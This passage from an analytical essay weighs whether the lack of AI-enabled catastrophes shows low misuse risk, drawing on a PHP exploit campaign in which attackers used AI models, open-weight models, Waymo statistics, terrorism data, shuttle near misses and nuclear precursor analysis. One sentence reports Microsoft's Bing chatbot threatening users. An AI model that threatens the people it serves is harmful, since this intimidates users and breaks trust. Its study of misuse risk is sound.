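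Later reports describe successful attacks on a small number of targets. On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) cited one security firm that had seen at least six successful attacks and another, Dream, that had found 24 compromised firewalls. Dream suspects a Chinese group, which had started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them down to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, the group only left itself a way back in. It went further on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The group had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, and Claude's coding tool was installed on its systems. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that attackers took password data from a European government body and that there were signs they had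 used AI agents.

On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The question would make little sense if mass exploitation had followed.

#### How much the response achieved

The flaws proved hard to exploit. In *I want my Wednesday back*, the developer Lucas Luitjes (2026) studied the best public attack code he could find and concluded that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of each server and a huge number of attempts, which the owner of a busy site would notice. He mocked security vendors who had told everyone to patch within 15 minutes. He admits that he does not write such attacks for a living, but Germany's cybersecurity agency also found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

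Timing supports this explanation. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers should have broken into a great many of those servers, which are the equivalent of Italy in the year-2000 case. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than 22.6 million internet-exposed systems were still potentially affected on 30 October, yet nobody had reported a compromised site running WordPress, the most popular PHP software for websites.

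The comparison is imperfect because some unpatched servers were still protected. Many sites use filters that block suspicious requests, and CrowdSec had such a filter working nearly four hours before the official patch. Two security firms that apparently had working attack code also kept it private. The security commentator Sanabria wrote in late October that "we lucked out" because the flaws were so tricky, but he also hoped the alarm had prompted people to patch critical systems while no reliable attack was public.

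I think difficulty was the main explanation for the first few days, and the response was part of the explanation after that. The successful attacks on firewalls show that a skilled group could adapt the method to a particular product within days, and each patch left that group one fewer system to attack. The episode is good evidence against the forecast of mass exploitation within minutes or hours. It is also some evidence that AI models available in October could not quickly turn a difficult flaw into an easy attack on everyone, since plenty of criminals had a reason to try. It is much weaker evidence about the next flaw, which may be easier to exploit. It also doesn't show that patching in a hurry was foolish, because few people could have known on 21 October how hard the attack would be.

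### Open-weight models as a comparison

Open-weight models can help show whether catastrophes have been absent because of safeguards or because AI models pose little danger. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces no account bans or company classifiers, and can often undo the training that makes the model refuse. If developers' safeguards were the main thing preventing catastrophes, we should expect some from the misuse of open-weight models of similar ability.

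Attackers do use these models, so the comparison has some meaning. Besides the firewall campaign, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes intrusions into government and financial systems in four countries, which the security firm Hunt.io discovered in June. The attackers may have used DeepSeek through the company's own service, where the company could in principle monitor them, but attackers don't have to use that service.

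*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, tested three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that they could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. There is still no known attack, and developers' safeguards can't be the explanation, because anyone with enough computing power has been able to run Llama 3.1 privately since July 2024. Either the model's help was less useful than the RAND researchers thought, or hardly anyone who wanted such a weapon used it, or an attacker needs more time. The first two explanations both mean that the danger at that level of capability is low.

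The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record and the rate of catastrophe being tested. In the invented example above, the risk without safeguards is 0.5 catastrophes a year under the protection explanation and 0.05 under the low-danger explanation. Two years without a catastrophe from an unsupervised model favour low danger by about 2.5 to 1, while three months favour it by only 1.1 to 1. Even the whole period since Llama 3.1 came out is very weak evidence against a risk as low as Righetti's 1% a year.

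The open-weight record also doesn't show what would happen without any safeguards, because police, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and people who defend computer networks were at work the whole time. Someone who wants to relax the rules for chatbots can cite the comparison, but it doesn't support cutting these other safeguards.

The comparison is weakest for the most capable models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and safeguards on closed models could matter most for the capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Even GLM-5.3 is too new to provide much of a test. Many attackers also still use Claude despite its supervision, which suggests that they find it more useful than models they could run privately.

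If open-weight models keep catching up, the safeguards on any closed model protect the public only until an equally capable model can be downloaded. An attacker whom a company has blocked can then switch to that model. Premise 4 could therefore fail even if no company weakened its safeguards. This would matter less if defenders had used the intervening months to repair software and improve the screening of DNA orders.

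## When a clean record is informative

Delay, concealment and safeguards all make a clean record weaker evidence of low risk than it first appears. In some fields, though, people rightly learn a lot from the fact that nothing has gone wrong. A clean record is strong evidence against a claim of high risk when five conditions hold:

1. The claim implies that events would probably have happened within the period the record covers.
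2. The record covers a lot of exposure, meaning many opportunities for an event.
3. The detection probability is high.
4. Conditions stayed much the same throughout the period and will continue to.
5. Smaller incidents and near misses are absent too, or much rarer than the claim implies. A near miss is an attempt or failure that could have become a catastrophe but did not.

All of these are matters of degree. When a claim is definite, exposure is large and detection is good, the absence of events would be surprising if the claim were true, so the likelihood ratio is high. If conditions are stable, we can apply the result to next year. Smaller incidents matter because they are usually much more common, so we can learn from their absence much sooner.

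### A record that people can build up

Road safety provides a good example of a clean record that would prove something. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles is

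n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R

To show with 95% confidence that cars are 99.9999989% reliable per mile, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a failure. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By 2015 Google's automated cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. If they had been as deadly as human drivers, they would still have had a 98.6% chance of avoiding one over that distance, so the record was almost no evidence of how deadly they were. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles of human driving, so about 4 million miles without one would be good evidence that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

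These distances assume that no deaths occur. If deaths do occur, researchers need to observe about 96 of them to measure the rate to within 20%. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their result applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's summary counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused death or serious injury, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, and it comes from counting an outcome more common than death alone.

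Waymo's record meets most of the conditions fairly well. The company knows its mileage exactly, and federal rules require it to report even minor crashes. The record is weakest on stability. Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the car nor its pattern of use changes (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, mailing-list post), but Waymo expanded into new cities while it was accumulating its mileage. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, that there are few severe crashes to count, and that much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners.

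Waymo can put a thousand more cars on the road and gain a thousand more car-years of experience in one year. Nobody can build up a record on AI catastrophes this way. There is only one world in which such a catastrophe could happen, so each year of waiting adds only one year to the record.

The consequences of a failure also differ. An automated car crash may kill someone, but the company can investigate, repair the fault and keep recording miles. With catastrophic misuse, the first failure would be the disaster that people were trying to prevent.

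Researchers can, however, build up evidence about parts of the risk. The AI Security Institute ran its simulated break-in a dozen times with one model, and a laboratory trial can test more than a hundred beginners at once. Such tests quickly show what attackers could do with AI, but not how many would try.

### Estimating large attacks from small ones

If catastrophes are too rare to count, we can sometimes estimate their frequency from smaller events of the same type, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Clauset and Woodard (2013) applied this idea to terrorism in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asking how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have been.

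One database lists 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007. Most killed only a few people. The sizes of those that killed at least ten roughly followed a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. That factor was about 25, so for every 25 attacks that killed at least ten people, roughly one killed at least 100, and attacks that killed at least 1,000 should be about 25 times rarer again.

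The researchers removed 9/11 from the data so that it would not affect the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people. The researchers fitted a power law to the remaining attacks and extended the curve to 2,749 deaths, the toll they used for New York. The estimated chance that any given deadly attack would be that large was about 1 in 37,000. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of that size is 0.36, which gives a 30% chance of at least one.

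Clauset and Woodard redrew the data at random 10,000 times and repeated the calculation to see how much chance might have distorted the result, which gave a range of 20% to 41%. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave estimates of 19% and 11%. When the researchers also let the data determine where the power law began, the estimate was 35%. They concluded that the chance of an attack that size over the 40 years was between 11% and 35%.

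Their conclusion hardly changed when they used only attacks up to 1998. By then the database covered three decades without an attack close to the scale of 9/11, which a sceptic could have cited as a clean record. But the smaller attacks already suggested that one attack on that scale in a few decades would not be very surprising.

Smaller attacks are also informative because the chance of a huge one rises with the total number. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year. The chance was 4–12% with about 400 attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 (about the 2007 level), and 64–94% with 10,000. By the usual counts, no single attack in that decade killed as many people as 9/11. Under the middle assumption, the chance of that outcome was 54–81%, so it is only weak evidence against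 the method.

We can roughly repeat the same calculation for terrorists who use chatbots. Suppose Tech Against Terrorism's cases numbered 30, all were deadly, and their sizes followed the same pattern as other terrorist attacks. We would then expect about 0.0008 attacks as large as 9/11 among them, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about whether AI makes terrorism deadlier. The low figure is reassuring only if AI doesn't change the pattern of sizes, and people who worry about AI misuse think it might.

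Other statisticians have criticized Clauset and Woodard's method. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), they questioned how best to model the most extreme events, and whether terrorist attacks are independent of one another and come from one unchanging distribution. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objects to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept part of this criticism. They say their assumption of a stable process is unlikely to hold over the long term, and that their estimates describe a world in which governments were already trying to prevent attacks.

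### Near misses and the shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he criticized how NASA officials had used the record of successful flights.

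NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the safe flights favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to 1.

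The condition of the shuttles after those flights was much more informative. Gas had eroded the seals on several of them, although the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. On one flight the erosion was only a third as deep as the damage that made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a beam in a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under a normal load, which would mean the design had failed even though the bridge was still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third next time. Feynman also pointed out that in Russian roulette, surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

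His report also describes how turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines kept cracking. The usual practice in aviation was to count a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade. By this definition, no engine had ever failed. Someone who counts only a national blackout as evidence about AI hacking can likewise keep the record clean, however far attackers get into the power companies.

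An absence of near misses can also support a low estimate. Feynman argued that if the true risk were 1 in 100,000, we would expect a long string of trouble-free flights. If the risk were larger, we should see faults and near misses before a vehicle is destroyed. Suppose there are typically ten near misses for every catastrophe. Three years without either would put the 95% upper bound at about one near miss a year, and therefore about one catastrophe every ten years. If we counted only catastrophes, the upper bound would be about one catastrophe a year.

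#### How nuclear regulators count near misses

American nuclear regulators make this kind of calculation routinely. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), they set up a programme for it in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. For each near miss, analysts estimate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given the safety equipment that still worked. When a plant has run for months with a broken part, they calculate how much this added to the chance of core damage. They generally call an event a "precursor" if the result is at least one in a million.

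*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts immediately set aside 141. They studied the other 24 and classed nine as precursors, and an inspection found a tenth precursor. In one of these events, a reactor in Texas lost outside power and shut down, and its emergency generators started. The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

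There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Because plants have to report such events, this is good evidence that American reactors did not become more dangerous in that decade. It is much better evidence than the absence of a meltdown, which we would have expected anyway.

Some precursors came much closer to an accident than others. Two of the 74 made up about 65% of the total risk. An older count in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* also shows a few events accounting for most of the risk. Of 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, only 262 exceeded the threshold, and three had a chance of core damage above one in ten. If we give every event the lowest probability in its range, the expected number of accidents is about 0.36, and those three events contribute 0.30.

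No comparable programme for AI misuse seems to exist. In the public count of AI-assisted attacks, a fraudulent phone call has the same weight as a break-in at a power company. To assess the break-ins at Swiss infrastructure operators as precursors, analysts would need to know what the attackers could reach, which protections remained, and how likely those protections were to fail. They would also need reports from organisations that would often prefer to keep quiet.

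### When small attacks differ in kind

A smaller incident is evidence about catastrophes only if it shares causes with them. The seal erosion on earlier shuttle flights was a partial failure of the part that later destroyed Challenger, and engineers could trace the steps from erosion to disaster. Many AI incidents have no such connection. For example, a thousand thefts using cloned voices would not make a nationwide blackout much more likely, because such a theft is not a step toward causing one.

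Break-ins at infrastructure operators are more relevant, because an attacker who wants to disrupt the equipment usually has to break in first. But if intruders leave the equipment alone because they would gain nothing by damaging it, their restraint is no evidence that a more hostile group would fail.

Killing ten times as many people with bombs generally takes more or bigger bombs, but a contagious disease spreads by itself once it has started. The number of deaths then depends mostly on the disease and the response to it. There may be few intermediate cases between an attempt that infects nobody and an epidemic, so a lack of medium-sized attacks is less reassuring for biological weapons than for bombs. For the same reason, a bombing planned with a chatbot is poor evidence about the risk of an epidemic.

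Clauset and Woodard suspect that much the same social and political processes produce small and large terrorist attacks, with a partial exception for chemical and biological weapons. Attacks with unconventional weapons are more likely than others to be very large, but they are rare at every size. A curve fitted mostly to shootings and bombings is therefore a weak guide to them.

### Four claims about AI misuse

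The table applies the conditions to four claims that people have made, or that sceptics have attributed to them.

| | GPT-2 will spread deception widely | Deepfakes will decide the 2024 elections | A wave of destructive AI cyberattacks will follow soon after April 2026 | A mass-casualty biological attack has about a 1% chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should events have happened by now? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
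| Exposure | Seven years of free downloads | Dozens of national elections | Eight months, with limited access to the strongest models | About three years |
| Would we know? | A flood of fakes, yes; single cases, often not | The fakes, mostly; their effect on votes, hardly | Yes | Usually, but perhaps not AI's part |
| Stable conditions? | Yes for GPT-2, no for later models | No | No | No |
| Are smaller incidents absent? | Mostly | No | No | Mostly |
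| Verdict | False for GPT-2 | Failed | Failed for 2026, open for later | Almost untested |

#### GPT-2

Casado and other sceptics treat GPT-2 as an early false alarm. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), but withheld the full version and published a much smaller one. The announcement lists four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI added that there might be others nobody had anticipated, but didn't mention weapons, mass casualties or attacks on infrastructure. The company called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

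OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smaller versions, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full model in November 2019. This was a weak test, because until then the public had been able to download only the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its own detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this demonstrated what the model could do and was not a case of misuse.

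The seven years since then are a much better test, because anyone could download the full model. No widespread use of it for deception has come to light. People who thought in 2019 that OpenAI could safely publish GPT-2 were right.

This verdict doesn't apply to larger models. In August 2019 OpenAI (2019) predicted that the problems would grow as models got larger, and the AI-assisted fraud and phishing of recent years support that prediction. The verdict also provides little evidence about catastrophic misuse, which OpenAI had not predicted. The case is a reason to be a little more sceptical when a company describes its newest model as too dangerous to release, but it is not evidence that a model able to break into a well-defended network is harmless.

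#### The 2024 elections

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators feared that deepfakes would mislead voters. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. The strongest version of the fear was that fake audio or video would change who won a major election.

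Some people did try to influence elections with deepfakes. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Biden won the primary anyway. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December, but the main allegation was about a coordinated TikTok campaign, not deepfakes.

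It is hard to measure whether a fake changes anyone's vote, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But a deepfake that decided a national election would have to reach a great many people, which would make it hard to hide, and nobody has identified one. The forecast's date has passed, and the sceptics were right. Casado deserves credit for that. Those who said only that deepfakes could influence an election don't deserve much credit for being right, because no result could have disproved their claim.

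The 2024 elections are weaker evidence about later elections, because making a convincing fake keeps getting cheaper. They do suggest that the quality of the fakes was never the main obstacle to swinging an election. Political lies found audiences long before deepfakes, and voters who have made up their minds are hard to persuade.

#### Destructive cyberattacks after April 2026

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, some people expected criminals with similar models to cause widespread destruction soon. A wave of such attacks would be easy to notice, and none had occurred by early December. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year also show that attackers had exploited few of the flaws that AI had helped to find.

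The strength of this evidence depends on how confident the forecaster was. If someone put the chance of a destructive wave by the end of November at 80%, the absence of one favours a person who expected none by 5 to 1. If the forecast was 10%, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1. Lambert was right that people who predicted rapid and unprecedented damage were likely to be wrong, and those people should say so.

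The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle what will happen in 2027 or 2028, because few attackers have had capable models for long. There have also been smaller incidents. The break-ins at infrastructure operators are the closest thing in the record of AI misuse to early warnings of a disaster, though nobody has shown how close any of them came to causing one.

#### A biological attack at 1% a year

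Righetti's central estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic caused with AI's help is close to 1%. Three years without a catastrophe are too few to show whether the risk is about that high or far lower.

Smaller events could help test the claim. If one attack in five starts an epidemic, as Righetti assumes, a 1% yearly risk of an epidemic implies a 5% yearly risk of an attack. The chance of no attack of any size in three years would still be about 86%. Foiled plots might be more common. If the police uncovered ten serious plots for every attack, we would expect them to uncover 1.5 plots in three years, and the chance of seeing none would be only 22%.

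The public record contains almost no plots of this kind. That would be moderate evidence against the 1% figure if we knew that the ratio was ten to one, but nobody knows the ratio, and lone attackers with laboratory training may be much harder to catch than people who buy poison online. The ratio would also have to apply to years in which AI gave beginners little practical help, whereas Righetti's 1% applies only once models can do more. So the lack of plots is slight evidence against a high estimate for the past few years, and almost no evidence against a high estimate for the next few.

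### What a missed deadline should cost

When a predicted disaster does not happen by the forecast date, forecasters often repeat the prediction with a later date. This can be reasonable, since the disaster may still happen, but the new probability should normally be lower than the old one.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone was 70% confident in a theory on which a destructive wave of AI cyberattacks had an 80% chance of happening each year. If the theory was wrong, they put the yearly chance at 2%. Their forecast for 2026 was therefore

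0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 57%

After a year without such a wave, their confidence in the theory should fall from 70% to 32% by Bayes' rule, and their forecast for 2027 should be 27%. After a second quiet year, their forecast for the following year should be 9%. Someone who forecasts 57% again each January is ignoring the evidence from the quiet years.

An exception is a forecast that depended on something that did not occur. Rob Wiblin's warning about Mythos was such a forecast, and he stated the condition in advance. Readers should give less weight to a condition the forecaster mentions only after the deadline, unless there is separate evidence that it mattered.

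Criticism of a failed forecast should also depend on the stated probability, so it would be unfair to mock a person who said 10% as much as one who said 90%. Sceptics who expected the calm summer of 2026 to continue into the autumn should likewise be less confident in their reasoning now.

A failed forecast should lower our trust in other forecasts that rest on the same reasoning. Someone who overestimated how quickly criminals would use one hacking model has probably overestimated it for the next model too. We should discount their opinion about biological weapons less, because it depends mostly on other facts. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, and its mild fears proved exaggerated for that model. This is a small reason to doubt his sense of how soon a new model becomes dangerous, but it has little bearing on his later argument about ability and motive.

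## From a probability to a policy decision

Someone who lowers a forecast after a quiet year still has to decide what to do about the remaining risk. Whether a risk that is low in the ordinary sense, such as a 1% chance of an attack each year, justifies a rule also depends on how many people an attack would kill, how much of that harm the rule would prevent, what burdens the rule would impose, and whether governments could still act in time if they waited for a first attack.

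### An expected-loss example

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. For epidemics started by lone attackers, Righetti estimates an expected loss of about 2,000 deaths a year without AI. If future models pass two tests of how much they help such attackers, and nobody adds safeguards, the estimate rises to 14,000. Those deaths would not be spread evenly over time, because only about one year in a hundred would bring such an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average.

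The US Federal Emergency Management Agency values preventing one death at about $8.75 million. At that value, the additional 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year. A rule that prevented half of them would be worth up to about $50 billion a year. Filters on a narrow class of biology questions would probably cost far less than that. A ban on using AI in biology might cost more than that, because it would delay new medicines.

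Three years without an epidemic hardly change this calculation. Someone who thinks the higher and lower estimates are equally likely would expect 8,000 deaths a year before those three years and about 7,920 after them. The record has more effect on people who take very high estimates seriously. If someone gives a 10% chance to the top of Righetti's range, about 13% a year, and a 90% chance to the central estimate, three years without an epidemic cut their expected loss by about 15%.

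Changing the assumptions has a much larger effect than the clean record. The table shows what happens to the additional 12,000 deaths.

| Assumption | Additional expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Righetti's central estimate | 12,000 |
| An average epidemic kills 100,000 people | about 500 |
| An average epidemic kills 10 million people | about 48,000 |
| AI only doubles the yearly chance | 2,000 |
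| AI also helps attackers find deadlier viruses | 50,000 |
| Median answers of the 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed the model | 6,000 |
| Median answers of the six experts alone | 2,000 |

Some assumptions also reinforce each other. If AI enabled a tenth of science graduates to make a virus but no more of them wanted to, the model's total would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If one graduate in a million also tried each year, the total would exceed 100,000.

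Even Righetti's central figure of 12,000 depends on the choice of method. Multiplying the rise in yearly probability, 0.9 percentage points, by 2.5 million deaths gives about 22,500, nearly twice as many. The difference seems to arise because Righetti reports the median of many simulations, while a few extremely deadly simulated epidemics pull the average well above the median. Someone deciding by expected loss should use the average.

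Righetti concludes that risks of this size call for "action, but not overreaction" and compares the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. That seems reasonable if models pass the two tests. Until they do, the figure of 12,000 supports having safeguards ready and repeating the tests often.

### The case for acting before an attack

A government can adjust its rules on fraud as cases come in, but the first engineered epidemic would already be a disaster. Some decisions also can't be reversed. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model after a developer has published it.

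The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, recommends no particular policy, but it explains why the evidence arrives late. Models improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and a model's test results don't reliably predict how it will behave in the world.

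In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He then asked a group of scholars for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered that evidence includes models, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. They added that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

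The nuclear comparison shows that a danger can be grave before it has caused any catastrophe, but it makes AI misuse look easier to predict than it is. Physicists could calculate the energy of a bomb, whereas predicting AI misuse requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack, which can't be measured in a laboratory.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. Companies disclose selectively. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise engineers to be careful about describing hazards in writing, because the documents could be used in court. A government that waits for companies to volunteer proof of danger before acting may therefore wait a long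 time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

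Their historical argument is weaker. They print a 1965 statement about tobacco beside a 2024 letter about AI and invite readers to guess which is which. The similarity shows that an industry can abuse calls for more evidence, but not that the calls are wrong in this case. By 1965 there was strong statistical evidence that smoking killed people, and the tobacco companies were disputing deaths that had already occurred. There have been no deaths from a catastrophic misuse of AI.

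The distinction between the two kinds of rule still holds despite this objection. Incident reports raise the detection probability, so future quiet years would be more informative. A sceptic who expects the quiet to continue should welcome that. Process rules do impose a burden, particularly on small developers, and the information they produce could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that lawmakers would adopt stricter rules only if they found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

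### The case for waiting or acting narrowly

Casado wants lawmakers to wait for evidence of AI's marginal risk, and Bommasani and colleagues also tell them to focus on what AI adds to the dangers of older technology. Marginal risk is the right measure, and Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths already uses it, since it excludes the 2,000 expected without AI. The disagreement is about how certain the figure has to be. If lawmakers must wait for a real-world demonstration of the marginal risk of catastrophe, they can act only after a catastrophe. They can meet Casado's demand and still act early if a careful estimate is enough, although he could fairly object that estimates ranging from 500 to 50,000 make it easy to choose the answer one wants.

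Precautions can also create dangers. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers several ways the arrival of very powerful AI could go badly. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies might reduce misuse, but it could also help a small group hold on to power. Barak therefore wants restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks", and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical risks.

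This principle still permits some rules against catastrophic misuse. Researchers can measure, for example, whether a model helps beginners make a virus. Barak supports limits on answers about biological weapons to "buy time" before open models give the same help. He would use that time to improve DNA order screening, early detection of new viruses and vaccine production. In computer security, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, and he considers giving defenders good tools at least as important as blocking attackers.

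In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and make resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover, their main approach to catastrophic risk. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. That warning applies less to modest measures aimed at human attackers, such as a filter on questions about viruses.

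Resilience works even against attackers who use an open-weight model or no AI at all. In Righetti's example, better vaccines and faster detection that halved the deaths in each epidemic would prevent 7,000 of the 14,000 expected deaths. Filters that stopped half of AI's contribution would prevent 6,000. The vaccines would also help in natural epidemics, so they may be worth buying even if AI misuse never becomes a serious threat. But vaccine factories take years to build, while a developer can add a filter before its next release. If the costs are reasonable, there is little reason to choose between resilience and filters.

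The two camps disagree less about what to do now than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and others had argued in an article that any "highly committal policy" should wait for strong evidence, and Casper and colleagues criticised them for it. Four months later the California report, with Bommasani as a lead writer, recommended outside assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which Casper and colleagues also recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal. The camps disagree mainly about expensive or irreversible measures, such as blocking the release of a model.

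### What uncertainty can't decide

When estimates vary this widely, people can be tempted to treat the uncertainty itself as a reason for a policy. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in 2023 in the context of human extinction, and the same reasoning comes up in debates about misuse.

Cowen argued that AI's long-term effects are as unpredictable as those of the printing press and fossil fuels, which nobody foresaw at the start. He concluded that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge". He added that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adjusts, so people who imagine the future at length tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

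Alexander (2023) replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that uncertainty would not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want would not show that the chance of an attack was 1%, because the items on the list are not equally likely.

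Past cases don't settle the question either, because each side can choose different ones. Alexander points out that none of a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Anyone who uses either figure has to argue that AI resembles the cases behind it more than it resembles the other set.

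Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't justify calm, but it doesn't justify alarm either. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this rule fails when two statements are related. A person can't give 50% both to "there will be an attack by 2030" and to "there will be an attack with a virus by 2030" without implying that every attack would involve a virus. Alexander doesn't use the rule for his own 33% estimate of the probability of extinction. He says it came from thinking about the question at length, so others can ask for his reasons and dispute them.

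Cowen's point about imagination also applies to misuse. A vivid account of how an attack might succeed is not evidence that one is likely. The many obstacles to an attack are less vivid, so they are easier to overlook. The remedy is to estimate the chance that an attacker overcomes each obstacle, as Righetti does, and to let critics change the numbers.

### Stating in advance what would change a rule

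People who disagree about the numbers can still agree on what would change their minds. Many AI companies already do part of this through if-then commitments. For example, if a model proves able to give beginners meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company adds stronger security and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of them built on such commitments. But the frameworks seldom set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

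A government could write a more complete version that also includes conditions for loosening a rule. Suppose that from January 2027 a law requires developers of the most capable models to filter dangerous questions about viruses and to report serious attempts at misuse. The law could include the following statement, whose thresholds are only illustrative.

| Observation by 31 December 2029 | Consequence |
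|---|---|
| A laboratory trial with at least 150 beginners finds that current models raise the share who complete the core tasks by ten percentage points | Tighten: outside testers must approve the filters before each release |
| Investigators confirm two serious AI-assisted attempts to make an epidemic virus within one year | Tighten: developers must also check the identity of anyone seeking advanced help with virology |
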